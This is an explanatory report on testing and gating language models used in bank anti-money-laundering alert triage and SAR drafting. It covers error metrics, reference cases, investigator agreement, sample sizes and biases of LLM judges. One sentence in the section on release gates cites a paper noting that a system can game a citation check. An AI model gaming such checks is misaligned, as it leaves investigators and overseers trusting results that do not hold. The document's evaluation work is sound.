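# Quality gates and human investigator review for language-model judgements in financial compliance

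## How compliance decisions are made and where language models enter

Banks must monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the authorities. In the United States, this anti-money-laundering (AML) duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a set of laws dating from 1970. Banks file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Casinos, securities brokers and money transmitters must file SARs too. Firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

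Most of the work comes before a suspicious activity report (SAR) is written. Monitoring software flags transactions, and someone has to review each alert and decide whether the activity is suspicious. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, nineteen US banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing about 640,000 SARs in the previous year. Much of this review involves reading customer files, payment messages and news reports, and writing case notes. Language models can do much of that, and firms have begun to use them. The difficulty is keeping them within a validated quality envelope, meaning the tasks, case types, system versions and error limits for which the firm has tested and approved a system.

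### The path of one alert

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,700 on Wednesday and $9,200 on Friday. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and people who want to avoid the report sometimes split a large sum into smaller deposits. This practice, known as structuring, is itself illegal. The bank's monitoring software has a rule for detecting it, and Friday's deposit triggers an alert that the account may need investigation.

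People wrote that rule, and other people are supposed to check it. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) sets common standards for the agencies that examine US banks. Under its *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the examiners' manual, management should be able to explain each threshold, and changes generally need the approval of the BSA compliance officer or senior management. Someone independent should also validate that the software detects what it is meant to. The FFIEC warns banks against setting alert volumes solely to suit existing staff.

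An investigator first triages the café alert. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), triage has three possible outcomes: dismiss the alert, keep monitoring the customer, or escalate to a full investigation. The investigator looks at the rule that triggered the alert, the surrounding transactions, what the bank knows about the customer, any earlier alerts, and the bank's own guidance on laundering patterns. Here, the investigator checks whether a café of this size takes in that much cash and whether the customer made similar deposits last spring. FinCEN and the banking agencies stated in joint answers to frequent questions (FinCEN, 2025) that deposits near the $10,000 line do not by themselves require a SAR. For a SAR to be required, the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rule.

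If the investigator escalates the alert, it becomes a case. Someone, often a more senior investigator, checks account records, linked customers and outside sources, then writes up the findings and recommends whether to file. The findings typically go to a final decision maker, who may be one person or a committee. If the decision is to file, staff complete the form and write the narrative, a free-text account of who did what and why it looks suspicious. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review gives it reason for suspicion rather than from the alert itself.

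Banks often decide not to file a SAR even after an alert has survived triage. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice on the burden of SAR paperwork, uses a bank survey in which 42% of such cases ended in a SAR. The FFIEC calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process, not on whether they would have decided each case the same way. This subjectivity complicates testing a language model on the work, because two competent people can disagree about the right answer.

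A supervisor acts as second reviewer and, in FinCEN's description, compares all or a sample of the filings with their supporting documents. The compliance function, under the BSA compliance officer, is responsible for the whole programme, including the monitoring rules, escalation procedures and training. Internal audit or an outside firm, independent of both, tests whether staff and software do what the written programme requires. The auditors should not report to the people whose work they test.

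How long this work takes is disputed. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed fifteen large banks and arrived at 21.41 staff hours per SAR, while FinCEN estimates 1.98. Part of the gap comes from what each side counts. The institute took the yearly hours of everyone who handles alerts, investigates, drafts or checks quality, and divided them by the number of SARs filed. Its figure therefore includes time spent on alerts and cases that did not lead to a SAR, which is the work banks most want to automate.

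Sanctions screening follows the same path. Software compares names against official lists, and an investigator clears or confirms each possible match. Customer onboarding and communications surveillance also work this way, except that onboarding flags concern a new client's documents or background, and surveillance flags concern an employee's messages.

### What the model does and what people still decide

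A language model can enter this path at several points, listed below in order of how much they leave to people, from most to least.

**Drafting the narrative.** At this stage a person has already decided to file a report, and the model drafts the narrative. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first tried simply giving raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asking for a narrative. This worked well for simple cases. When a case had several subjects, overlapping crimes and a long transaction history, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when told to add nothing. Investigators then had to check and correct so much that the time savings disappeared. Those models are now several generations old and the error rates will have changed, but a draft still saves time only if checking it takes less time than writing it. Naik and colleagues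 then split the job among specialised components, with one that detects the type of crime, one that writes and one that checks the draft against the rules. Investigators review and revise the result.

**Gathering evidence.** The model collects the material from which a person draws a conclusion. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real blockchain incidents, includes an agent that spends most of its run gathering evidence. It receives a case with a time window and some initial clues. It chooses a query, reads the transactions returned, and uses them to choose the next query. When it has no more queries to make, it submits a structured result. In a bank, an investigator who received a file compiled this way would still make every decision, but on evidence the model had selected. If the agent never looked at an account, that account would be missing from the file, and the investigator would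 see no sign of the omission there.

**Proposing a disposition.** The model recommends an outcome and a person accepts or rejects it. In Torres and colleagues' design, the model returns one of the three triage outcomes with a confidence level, a rationale citing specific evidence, and suggested next steps. The investigator still makes the final decision but starts from the model's recommendation, and it is an open question how often people overrule an answer they have already been given.

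**Closing the alert.** The model's decision takes effect without prior human review. The nearest official precedent, *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), concerns conventional software. In it, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told a bank that it could file structuring SARs straight from an alert, with no manual investigation, on several conditions. The automatic process excludes customers who have an earlier SAR, and those who have other kinds of alert or wires to high-risk countries at about the same time. Any new alert within 90 days sends the customer to an investigator, and staff review a sample of the filed reports by hand. The OCC reasoned that structuring calls for less complex judgement than other kinds of suspicious activity.

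The café owner, with no history, might well go through that process without human review. But the bank in that precedent had asked to file reports automatically, not to dismiss alerts, so its typical error would be an unnecessary report. A model that dismisses alerts automatically would instead fail to report suspicious activity, leaving no report for anyone to question. Even for automatic filing, the OCC warned that suspicious activity could go unreported when no one takes a closer look.

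### Counting the errors

A triage decision can go wrong in two ways, whoever makes it. A miss, or false negative, is a suspicious case that the system dismissed. A false positive is a harmless case that it flagged or escalated. The table compares two invented systems on the same 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are suspicious. One system reads the alerts, and the other dismisses them all.

| | Reads the alerts | Dismisses everything |
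|---|---:|---:|
| Suspicious, escalated | 180 | 0 |
| Suspicious, dismissed (misses) | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless, escalated (false positives) | 900 | 0 |
| Harmless, dismissed | 8,900 | 9,800 |
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 98% |
| Recall | 90% | 0% |
| Precision | 16.7% | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. The second system is 98% accurate because it is right about all 9,800 harmless alerts, but it is useless because it misses all 200 suspicious ones. The first system finds 180 of those 200, and its accuracy is lower only because it also escalates some harmless alerts. Recall is the share of suspicious alerts that a system escalates, which is 180 out of 200 for the first system and zero for the second. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are suspicious. For the first system, that is 180 out of 1,080, or about one in six. Precision is undefined for the second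 system because it escalates nothing.

The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of alerts that are actually suspicious, which is 2% here. Real base rates are similar or far lower. The Bank Policy Institute figures imply about four SARs per hundred alerts, which is probably too high because the banks included fraud reports in their SAR counts but only AML alerts in their alert counts. In sanctions screening, the same banks reported a median true match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, so a system that never matched anyone would be almost perfectly accurate.

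A system's precision also depends on the base rate in the test. In *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) used records from the Danish bank Spar Nord to generate 20,000 artificial alerts for researchers. About 17% of these have the outcome "reported", though they caution that this share need not match the bank's own. If the first system in the table were run on alerts with that base rate, and its error rates for each kind of case stayed the same, its precision would rise from 17% to about 67%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate of the test that produced it.

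Some studies combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Torres and colleagues report an F1 of 0.62 for escalations on synthetic data, the highest of the methods they compared. If precision and recall were equal, each would be 62%, and the system would have failed to escalate 38 of every 100 alerts that deserved it. But a system with few misses and many false positives could have the same score as one with many misses and few false positives, and the difference matters a great deal to a bank.

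### Why a miss is worse than a false positive

A false positive at triage creates extra work. In PYMNTS's *AI Moves Compliance From Detection to Investigation* (2026), Baran Ozkan, who runs the compliance-software company Flagright, puts the cost of resolving one at $10 to $30. He has a product to sell, but the order of magnitude is plausible for a simple alert. A false positive that becomes a case takes longer. FinCEN allows 20 minutes for the review and 25 for writing up a decision not to file, so an hour is a fair minimum once the time to assemble the file is included. But the error is discovered when an investigator opens the case, finds nothing wrong and records that. A bank can therefore count its false positives and work out which rule or prompt produces them.

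A miss gives no such signal, because nobody has a reason to reopen a dismissed alert unless the bank samples its dismissals, the customer triggers another alert, or the police make inquiries. That can take years, and the money keeps moving in the meantime. The record may also contain little explanation, because FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed in 2025 that firms have no duty to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report.

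Banks get little feedback even on the cases they do report. The American Bankers Association complains that a bank typically "hears nothing more" after filing a SAR, and banks that tracked the matter told the Bank Policy Institute that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. A needless SAR can therefore go as unnoticed as a missed case. Poor feedback also makes the table's "200 suspicious alerts" a simplifying assumption. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* used transactions that the Norwegian bank DNB had labelled as suspicious after careful investigation, but it could not establish which ones were money laundering because it lacked the authorities' findings. Recall on such data measures the share of cases the bank judged suspicious that a model also flags, so a model loses no recall by missing a scheme that investigators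 have always overlooked.

A specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters observes that institutions sanctioned over suspicious activity reports (SARs) were sanctioned for failing to file them, and many banks accordingly file when in doubt. Language models could strengthen this tendency by making reports easier to write. The same specialist expects AI agents to bring more SARs, but "not necessarily better" ones. Telling the model to escalate whatever it is unsure about therefore doesn't solve the firm's problem, because it leaves investigators and the police to find the useful reports among the rest. The firm has to decide how many false positives it will accept to avoid one miss, and then check that the system keeps to that ratio.

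A firm can check a language model's judgements at several points. Before a system handles live alerts, the firm can test it on reference cases, which are past or constructed cases with agreed answers, and hold back any version that fails a release gate. In daily use, automatic checks can stop a faulty output before anyone relies on it, and a routing rule can send uncertain or disputed cases to investigators, whose own review also needs testing. After release, the firm can watch for changes in the results and re-examine a sample of the alerts the system dismissed. An audit trail records how each decision was made, so an outsider can check it later.

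## The cases a system is tested on

A bank's past decisions on alerts are poor evidence of the right answer, so counting how often a triage system matches them shows little about how good the system is. This would be the easiest test to run, because the bank already has thousands of old alerts with decisions recorded.

### Why past decisions are weak labels

A suspicious activity report (SAR) in the archive records someone's suspicion, not a proven crime. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a data generator developed with the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, describes SARs as noisy labels that often contain "unverified or subjective suspicions". Researchers still use them because court-confirmed laundering cases are rare. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a paper on insurance claims, says developers typically train models to predict SARs instead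 of confirmed crime.

A dismissal is even weaker evidence, because banks rarely re-examine dismissed alerts and a missed case stays in the archive as a harmless one. If a new system correctly escalates that case, the test counts it as a false positive.

A bank can't measure how much this distorts its own archive, but a simulation can give some idea. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive schemes are confirmed about half as often as standard ones. Ranking models on those labels favours models that are good at detecting easily confirmed crimes. These figures describe a simulation rather than an actual bank, but real archives are probably skewed in the same direction.

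### Building a reference case

In a reference case, a new decision made under controlled conditions replaces the old one. The answer is what competent investigators conclude from the file under the bank's current policy. Usually no one knows whether the customer laundered money.

At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 alerts contains only about 20 suspicious ones, so the bank samples escalated and dismissed alerts separately and takes a larger share of the rare case types. It needs the dismissed alerts because they include the misses. It also has to record how heavily it sampled each group. If it took one in fifty of the dismissed alerts, each of them should count fifty times when the bank estimates precision on its normal stream of alerts. Without this weighting, the estimate can be far too high. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system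 flagging everything has a precision of 33.3% on a sample with one criminal transaction for every two harmless ones, but 0.123% on the full test data.

Next, someone removes the old decision from each file, along with anything the bank learned later. Two investigators then each decide the case without seeing each other's answer or the system's. In *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting*, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021) simulated reviewers who influence one another. Each simulated reviewer was right 75% of the time, and voting continued until one answer led by three votes. The winning answer was right 96% of the time when votes were independent, but only 88% of the time when each reviewer had a 30% chance of repeating the previous vote.

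If the two investigators agree, their answer becomes the reference answer. If they disagree, a more senior investigator reads both sets of reasons, decides, and writes down why. Sometimes they disagree because the policy has a gap, and then the bank should fix the policy or mark the case as disputed. Disputed cases are still useful for testing whether the system passes them to a person.

A majority vote is quicker. *RiskTagger* (2025), a tool that labels cryptocurrency accounts, used experts' majority votes as the correct answers because judgements about laundering are subjective, and the tool matched them on 95 of 113 accounts. But a vote does not record the reasons, and a narrow majority looks like unanimity. When most reviewers misread the same kind of case, extra votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. In a public set of bird photographs that Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis used,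 most people gave the wrong answer on about a third of the images.

Finally, the bank stores the case. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes records that contain the input, the policy version, the required output format, the reference answer, and tags such as laundering pattern, language and length of evidence. The policy version matters because a café's deposits might call for escalation under last year's policy but only monitoring under this year's. If the record omitted the version, the test could mark a correct answer wrong. The tags let the bank calculate error rates for each case type.

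### How often investigators agree

The two blind decisions also show how reliable the reference answers are. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading here, because two people who dismiss almost everything will agree almost always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them escalates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose investigators A and B decide the same 100 alerts:

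| | B escalates | B dismisses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A escalates | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| A dismisses | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 90 alerts, so pₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would escalate 0.16 × 0.14 = 0.022 of the alerts and both would dismiss 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.722, so pₑ is about 0.745. Kappa is therefore 0.155 / 0.255, or 0.61. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of annotated legal arguments, reproduces a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. "Substantial" seems generous here, because they agree on only 10 of the 20 alerts that either of them escalates.

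Kappa can also seem too low when one answer dominates. In *AStockArena* (2026), a test of financial agents, two sets of annotations matched on 94.4% of 1,293 items, but almost every label was "coherent". Chance agreement was therefore 89.1%, and kappa was only 0.49. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.94 on nearly the same labels. A bank should keep the full table of counts because no single coefficient can replace it.

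Published figures for bank investigators are scarce. The best data come from Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, who obtained 1,000 alerts from a real review process, with decisions by 21 junior and 21 senior investigators. The juniors' decisions matched the agreed answers 74.7% of the time on average, and the seniors' 84.0%. Since only 19.2% of the alerts should have been escalated, a system that dismissed every alert would have been right 80.8% of the time, more often than the average junior.

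Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis give no kappa, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If errors were independent and equally common on suspicious and harmless alerts, two juniors would agree on 62% of alerts (kappa 0.17) and two seniors on 73% (kappa 0.35). Real agreement is probably higher, because a confusing alert tends to mislead both investigators. The data came through an anonymous collaborator who manages outsourced work for banks, so it is hard to say how typical these investigators are.

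Agreement between human reviewers varies widely in related tasks. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), pairs of clinicians from one group reviewing patient-monitoring alerts agreed on 61% to 73% of cases, with kappas of 0.23 to 0.45. In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), agreement between two trained annotators averaged 0.68 on victims' reports, but was just under 0.5 on two questions with fewer than 30 positive cases. Among three people who checked 28 language-model outputs for Nitarach and colleagues, agreement was only 0.10 on one step of the scoring rubric.

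A bank therefore has to measure how much its own investigators agree, which an average of their scores doesn't show. Naik and colleagues had six investigators rate the SAR narratives drafted by Co-Investigator AI, and the average for completeness was 70%. The investigators could have produced that average whether or not they agreed.

### Synthetic data and real incidents

Banks can't publish their customers' records, so most researchers test on synthetic data. Three public datasets are in common use:

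| Dataset | What it contains | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| IBM AML (AMLworld) | Transactions labelled as laundering or harmless, some with one of eight patterns | Simulation of people and companies |
| SAML-D | Transactions labelled suspicious or not, with laundering patterns | Synthetic; the licence bars commercial use |
| SynthAML (Jensen and colleagues) | 20,000 alerts and 16 million transactions | Statistical model fitted to Spar Nord's records |

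The main advantage of synthetic transactions is that their labels are complete. IBM's paper *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023) points out that much of the laundering in real data is never detected, whereas the builders of a simulator know which transactions are criminal because they generated them.

The main weakness of synthetic data is that the builders decide which schemes to include. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) warns of detection bias when synthetic data contain the patterns a model is trained to find. In *KONTOGRAPH*, one author wrote both the simulator and the detector, and could not rule out that the planted schemes were easier to spot than real ones. A good score on such data is weak evidence that a system will catch schemes the builders did not think of, or criminals who change their methods once a bank starts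 catching them.

The three datasets also lack most of what an investigator reads, such as customer files, case notes and the bank's policy. Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang had to add policy text and pattern definitions to each record before a language model could work on it. Torres and colleagues also tested their triage method on synthetic benchmarks and simulators, so their results don't show how it would handle a bank's own files.

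Even a careful test on synthetic data can go wrong. Nitarach and colleagues ran seven open-weight language models on IBM data, and the models flagged so many harmless transactions that their precision was about the same as if they had flagged everything. But the prompts never clearly identified the transaction to be judged, and in 324 of the 3,753 cases from one of the two tests, the prompt left it out altogether. Nitarach and colleagues therefore do not attribute the errors to the models' reasoning alone. They have released corrected prompts but have not yet run a language model on them. A bank could easily make the same mistake, and the simplest safeguard is for someone to read a few dozen prompts exactly as the model receives them.

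*AMLBench*, from November 2026, uses real incidents instead. It covers 24 cryptocurrency cases between 2018 and 2025, with 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. Two earlier studies had traced the funds and labelled the transfers involved in laundering. Without access to those labels, the agent must list the transfers it classifies as part of the case. The main experiment used the model GPT-6 Astra, with one run per case and at most 50 rounds of queries.

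Averaged over the 24 cases, precision was 81% and recall 60%. In the three largest cases, more than 85% of the transfers the agent submitted were correct, but recall was below 2% because the agent stopped after retrieving less than 2.5% of the relevant transfers. The average gives a case with 20 relevant transfers the same weight as one with 431,719. With all the cases pooled, the agent found about 12,000 of 691,539 relevant transfers, or 1.7%.

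The agent made some of the other errors when selecting its final list. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only one. In the Lendf.Me case, it left out 193 transfers it had retrieved, but 192 of those had a value of zero. An investigator might well have done the same, so labels on real incidents also need adjudication.

These results are more relevant to a bank's evidence gathering than to its triage. Every case begins with known stolen or suspect funds, so the agent never has to decide whether an ordinary customer's behaviour is suspicious. It can also follow money across a public ledger, whereas a bank mostly sees its own side of each payment.

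### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system makes no errors on n reference cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The bank can therefore claim an error rate under 1% after 300 cases with no errors, but only under 10% after 30. A single error in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the bank would then need about 475 cases with only that one error to bring it back under 1%.

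Only cases where an error could occur count towards the sample size for that error. A system can miss only suspicious cases, and if 2% of alerts are suspicious, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. Even if the system catches all six, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

When a test does find errors, a confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. A system that escalates 180 of 200 suspicious alerts has a recall of 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. If it escalates 18 of 20, recall is still 90%, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The final test in *KONTOGRAPH* had only 44 confirmed positives, too few to separate neighbouring models in the middle of its ranking.

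Each rare case type needs its own sample for the same reason. Suppose a bank tests a system on 600 suspicious cases and it misses none:

| Case type | Suspicious cases | 95% upper bound on misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Structuring | 450 | 0.7% |
| Rapid movement through new accounts | 110 | 2.7% |
| False trade invoices | 30 | 9.5% |
| Human trafficking | 10 | 26% |
| All types | 600 | 0.5% |

The test measures almost nothing about how well the system detects trafficking, even though the bottom row looks excellent. A system that missed all ten trafficking cases would still have an overall recall of 98.3%. Large datasets do not solve this problem by themselves. One of the two IBM tests that Nitarach and colleagues used has over a million transactions, but only 32 of them are labelled as part of a stack, a layered series of transfers that is one of the eight patterns.

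The 3/n rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use. Three hundred variations on thirty files provide little more evidence than thirty cases. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A system with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of missing none of 300 suspicious cases. If a bank tries ten unrelated systems of that quality, the chance that at least one misses none is about 40%. The bank should therefore reserve some cases for the final test only and keep them away from the people who write the prompts.

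### The validated quality envelope

A validated quality envelope is a list of approved combinations of task, case type and system version. A combination belongs on the list only if, for every kind of error the bank has set a limit for, the 95% upper bound from testing is below that limit. Untested combinations are outside the envelope. The system version includes the model, prompt, settings, data sources and policy text, so changing any of these takes the system outside the envelope until it passes the release gate again.

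Here is a specimen for one task, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating a structuring alert |
| Approved case type | Cash deposits by cafés and restaurants that have been customers for at least a year |
| Excluded | Customers with an earlier SAR, another open alert or an incomplete file |
| System version | Model build 3, prompt 14, settings 2, data sources 5, policy of 1 September 2026 |
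| Reference cases | 400 suspicious and 1,000 harmless, each decided blind by two investigators; kappa 0.71 |
| Misses | 1 in 400; upper bound 1.2%; limit 1.5% |
| False positives | 120 in 1,000; upper bound about 14%; limit 15% |
| Tested but not approved | Car dealers: no misses in 60 suspicious cases, upper bound 4.9% |
| Use | An investigator accepts or rejects every recommendation |
| Expiry | Any version change, or six months |

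The café owner with three deposits just under $10,000 falls inside this envelope if the café has been a customer for a year and none of the exclusions applies. If a foreign wire triggers a second alert, the case falls outside the envelope and an investigator handles it without the system's recommendation. Car dealers are also outside. The system made no mistakes on them, but 60 cases are too few to show that its error rate is within the 1.5% limit.

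Errors in the reference answers restrict how low the error limits can be. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a perfect system will appear to get 2% of the cases wrong. A system that scores much better than that has probably learned to repeat the investigators' mistakes.

### What published evaluations leave out

A bank choosing a system may find little of this information in published research. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 49 sources, 18 of which dealt with fraud and investigation, including anti-money-laundering work. None of those 18 reported the time per decision, the cost per decision in dollars, or calibration, meaning whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Only three included evidence from reviewers or users, and most lacked tests against deliberate attacks.

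One of the more detailed evaluations covered 500 automated investigations of credit-card fraud. It measured the quality of the evidence and the number of tokens used, but it did not set out which outputs would trigger an automatic action. Gabani proposes five questions that any evaluation should answer:

- How quickly must the workflow respond, and how many cases will use the model?
- What does each decision cost?
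- Which outputs trigger an action, and which go to a person?
- Does the evidence support the model's reasons?
- What happens when someone attacks the system?

Gabani regards a system without answers to most of these as a prototype. Gabani classified every source alone, so the review has no figure for agreement between reviewers, and it contains little on fraud at traditional banks. Gabani also ran a targeted search for moderation systems in live use, but not for speed and cost figures in fraud work. Banks and vendors may have measured all of this privately. Even so, another bank's error rates would apply to that bank's customers and policy, so a buyer would still need its own reference cases.

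## The gate a system must pass before release

A bank should put even small changes to its triage system through the release gate before they reach live alerts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found in experiments that additions meant to improve a prompt changed output format, use of sources and instruction-following in different directions. An engineer who measured only one of the three could have mistaken a harmful change for an improvement.

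In *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, Naik and colleagues describe one such gate for AML work, with six stages. A change to the model, prompt or settings goes through these stages outside the live system.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Investigator adjudication | Sampled cases | Reference answers, with policy version and case type |
| 2. Schema and policy checks | The candidate's outputs | Pass or fail on each fixed rule |
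| 3. Reference metrics | Outputs and reference answers | Similarity scores |
| 4. LLM judges | Outputs, evidence and a rubric | Scores, a short rationale, and a confidence level or abstention |
| 5. Promotion decision | All results for the candidate and the current system | Promote the candidate or roll it back |
| 6. Shadow and canary monitoring | Live alerts | Differences between the two systems in use |

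The paper reports no test of whether this gate prevents bad releases. Its experiments measure serving speed. Tuning raised throughput from about 630 to 3,600 requests an hour on prompts built from synthetic data. Naik and colleagues don't say how many versions the gate blocked, or whether any of those would have done harm. Their quality figures come from small pilots. In one, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B identified the crimes behind suspicious activity with about 85% recall and precision on four samples. That figure presumably counts labels within the cases, since no fraction of four cases is close to 85%. Even four correct answers out of four would support only a lower bound of about 47% on the true success rate (one-sided, 95%). The stages are sensible, but evidence on how well each one works must come from other sources, most of which cover tasks other than AML.

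### Fixed rules and text overlap

Investigator adjudication produces the reference cases, so its limits affect every later stage. The gate can't test a situation that is missing from the reference set, and if the investigators share a mistake, the gate will enforce it.

In the second stage, ordinary code checks that the output is in the required format, no field is missing, the label is on the approved list, and the text cites evidence and contains nothing prohibited. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they don't establish whether a well-formed answer is true. A recommendation to dismiss the café alert could cite two real transactions in perfect format and still be wrong. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a similar citation check for a marketing assistant and lists as a known limitation that a system can game the check.

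Because a triage recommendation has only three possible outcomes, code can also compare it with the reference answer, without using a language model. This comparison gives the recall and precision figures. Free text, meaning the rationale for a recommendation or a SAR narrative, is harder to check.

The third stage scores free text by its similarity to a reference text. BLEU, designed for machine translation, is based on the share of word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, designed for summaries, is usually based on the share of sequences in the reference that also occur in the output. Suppose the reference rationale for the café alert is "The deposits are consistent with the café's takings and do not suggest structuring." One system writes "The deposits are not consistent with the café's takings and do suggest structuring." This contradicts the reference but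 uses the same thirteen words, so the single-word overlap is 100%, and nine of its twelve word pairs also match. Another system writes "Daily cash matches sales at a business this size; no sign of splitting." This agrees with the reference but shares no words with it, so it scores zero.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests this weakness on 200 question-answer pairs, which the researchers chose to include many cases where ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. Human annotators, who agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.80), agreed with the LLM judge far more often than with ROUGE, which missed many serious factual errors. Because the researchers selected for disagreement, the result shows which method is more reliable when the two disagree, but not how often they disagree.

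Naik and colleagues also use cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of meaning and therefore handles paraphrase better. But two narratives about the same customer and the same deposits can be close in topic but reach opposite conclusions, so similarity scores are useful for detecting changes in templated text but shouldn't determine whether a judgement passes.

### What an LLM judge can and cannot score

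An LLM judge reads the evidence, the output and a rubric, and scores the output. Unlike an overlap score, it can in principle tell which of the two café rationales is right. Investigators write the rubric, which for a triage rationale might cover whether every cited transaction is in the file, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the rationale leaves out a fact that would change the conclusion. Separate scores for each criterion are better than one overall grade because, as *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) points out for financial applications, a system can do well on tone and fluency while failing on factual grounding or escalation.

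The gate will also miss defects that its rubric doesn't cover. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scored its conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, it caught two of nine recurring problems.

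The judge flagged much of this, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described faults in confirming orders or tracking the cart, and 113 of them were filed under "brand voice" because the rubric had no better category. None of the notes made the gate fail, because its software reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks and never read the judge's scores. A bank could make both mistakes, even though AML is very different from selling coffee. A rubric for SAR narratives with headings for clarity, completeness and style has no obvious place to record that the draft names the wrong beneficiary. To check that the gate acts on the judge's scores, the bank can submit a version of the system it knows is bad and see whether the gate stops it.

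To choose a judge, Naik and colleagues compare candidates against investigators' scores and pass/fail decisions, and examine the failures for each case type. They then test the candidates by swapping the order of answers, hiding the names of the models, changing a text's length without changing its content, and adding badly scanned documents and rare crimes. Overall agreement with investigators is a poor guide, as accuracy is for triage, because a judge that passes everything scores well whenever most outputs are good. The bank therefore needs to measure both sensitivity, the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that it fails.

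The judge's version matters as well. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Switching to the new version changed between 37% and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. One new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different and relevant rationale for each. Adjusting the pass mark would correct for a judge that had only become more lenient, but not for one that ranked the proposals differently or no longer told them apart. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 calls on known items before a new judge scores anything important. A bank that upgrades its judge therefore can't compare the new judge's scores with the old judge's. The new judge has to rescore the current system's outputs as well as score those of the system awaiting release.

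### Comparing two drafts, and the biases that result

A narrative is hard to score on an absolute scale because several quite different drafts may be acceptable. For such tasks, Naik and colleagues prefer a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees the candidate system's draft beside the current system's and picks the better one. This comparison can't show whether either draft is good enough to file, and biases unrelated to quality can affect the judge's choice.

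The order of the drafts has a large effect on the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles, all cut to a similar length. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested judges in several languages, the judges favoured the first answer in every language and on every criterion.

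The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same draft wins twice. Zarei and colleagues also let judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these two changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%. A judge that gives the same answer in both orders can still be wrong, and the study did not compare the verdicts with human preferences.

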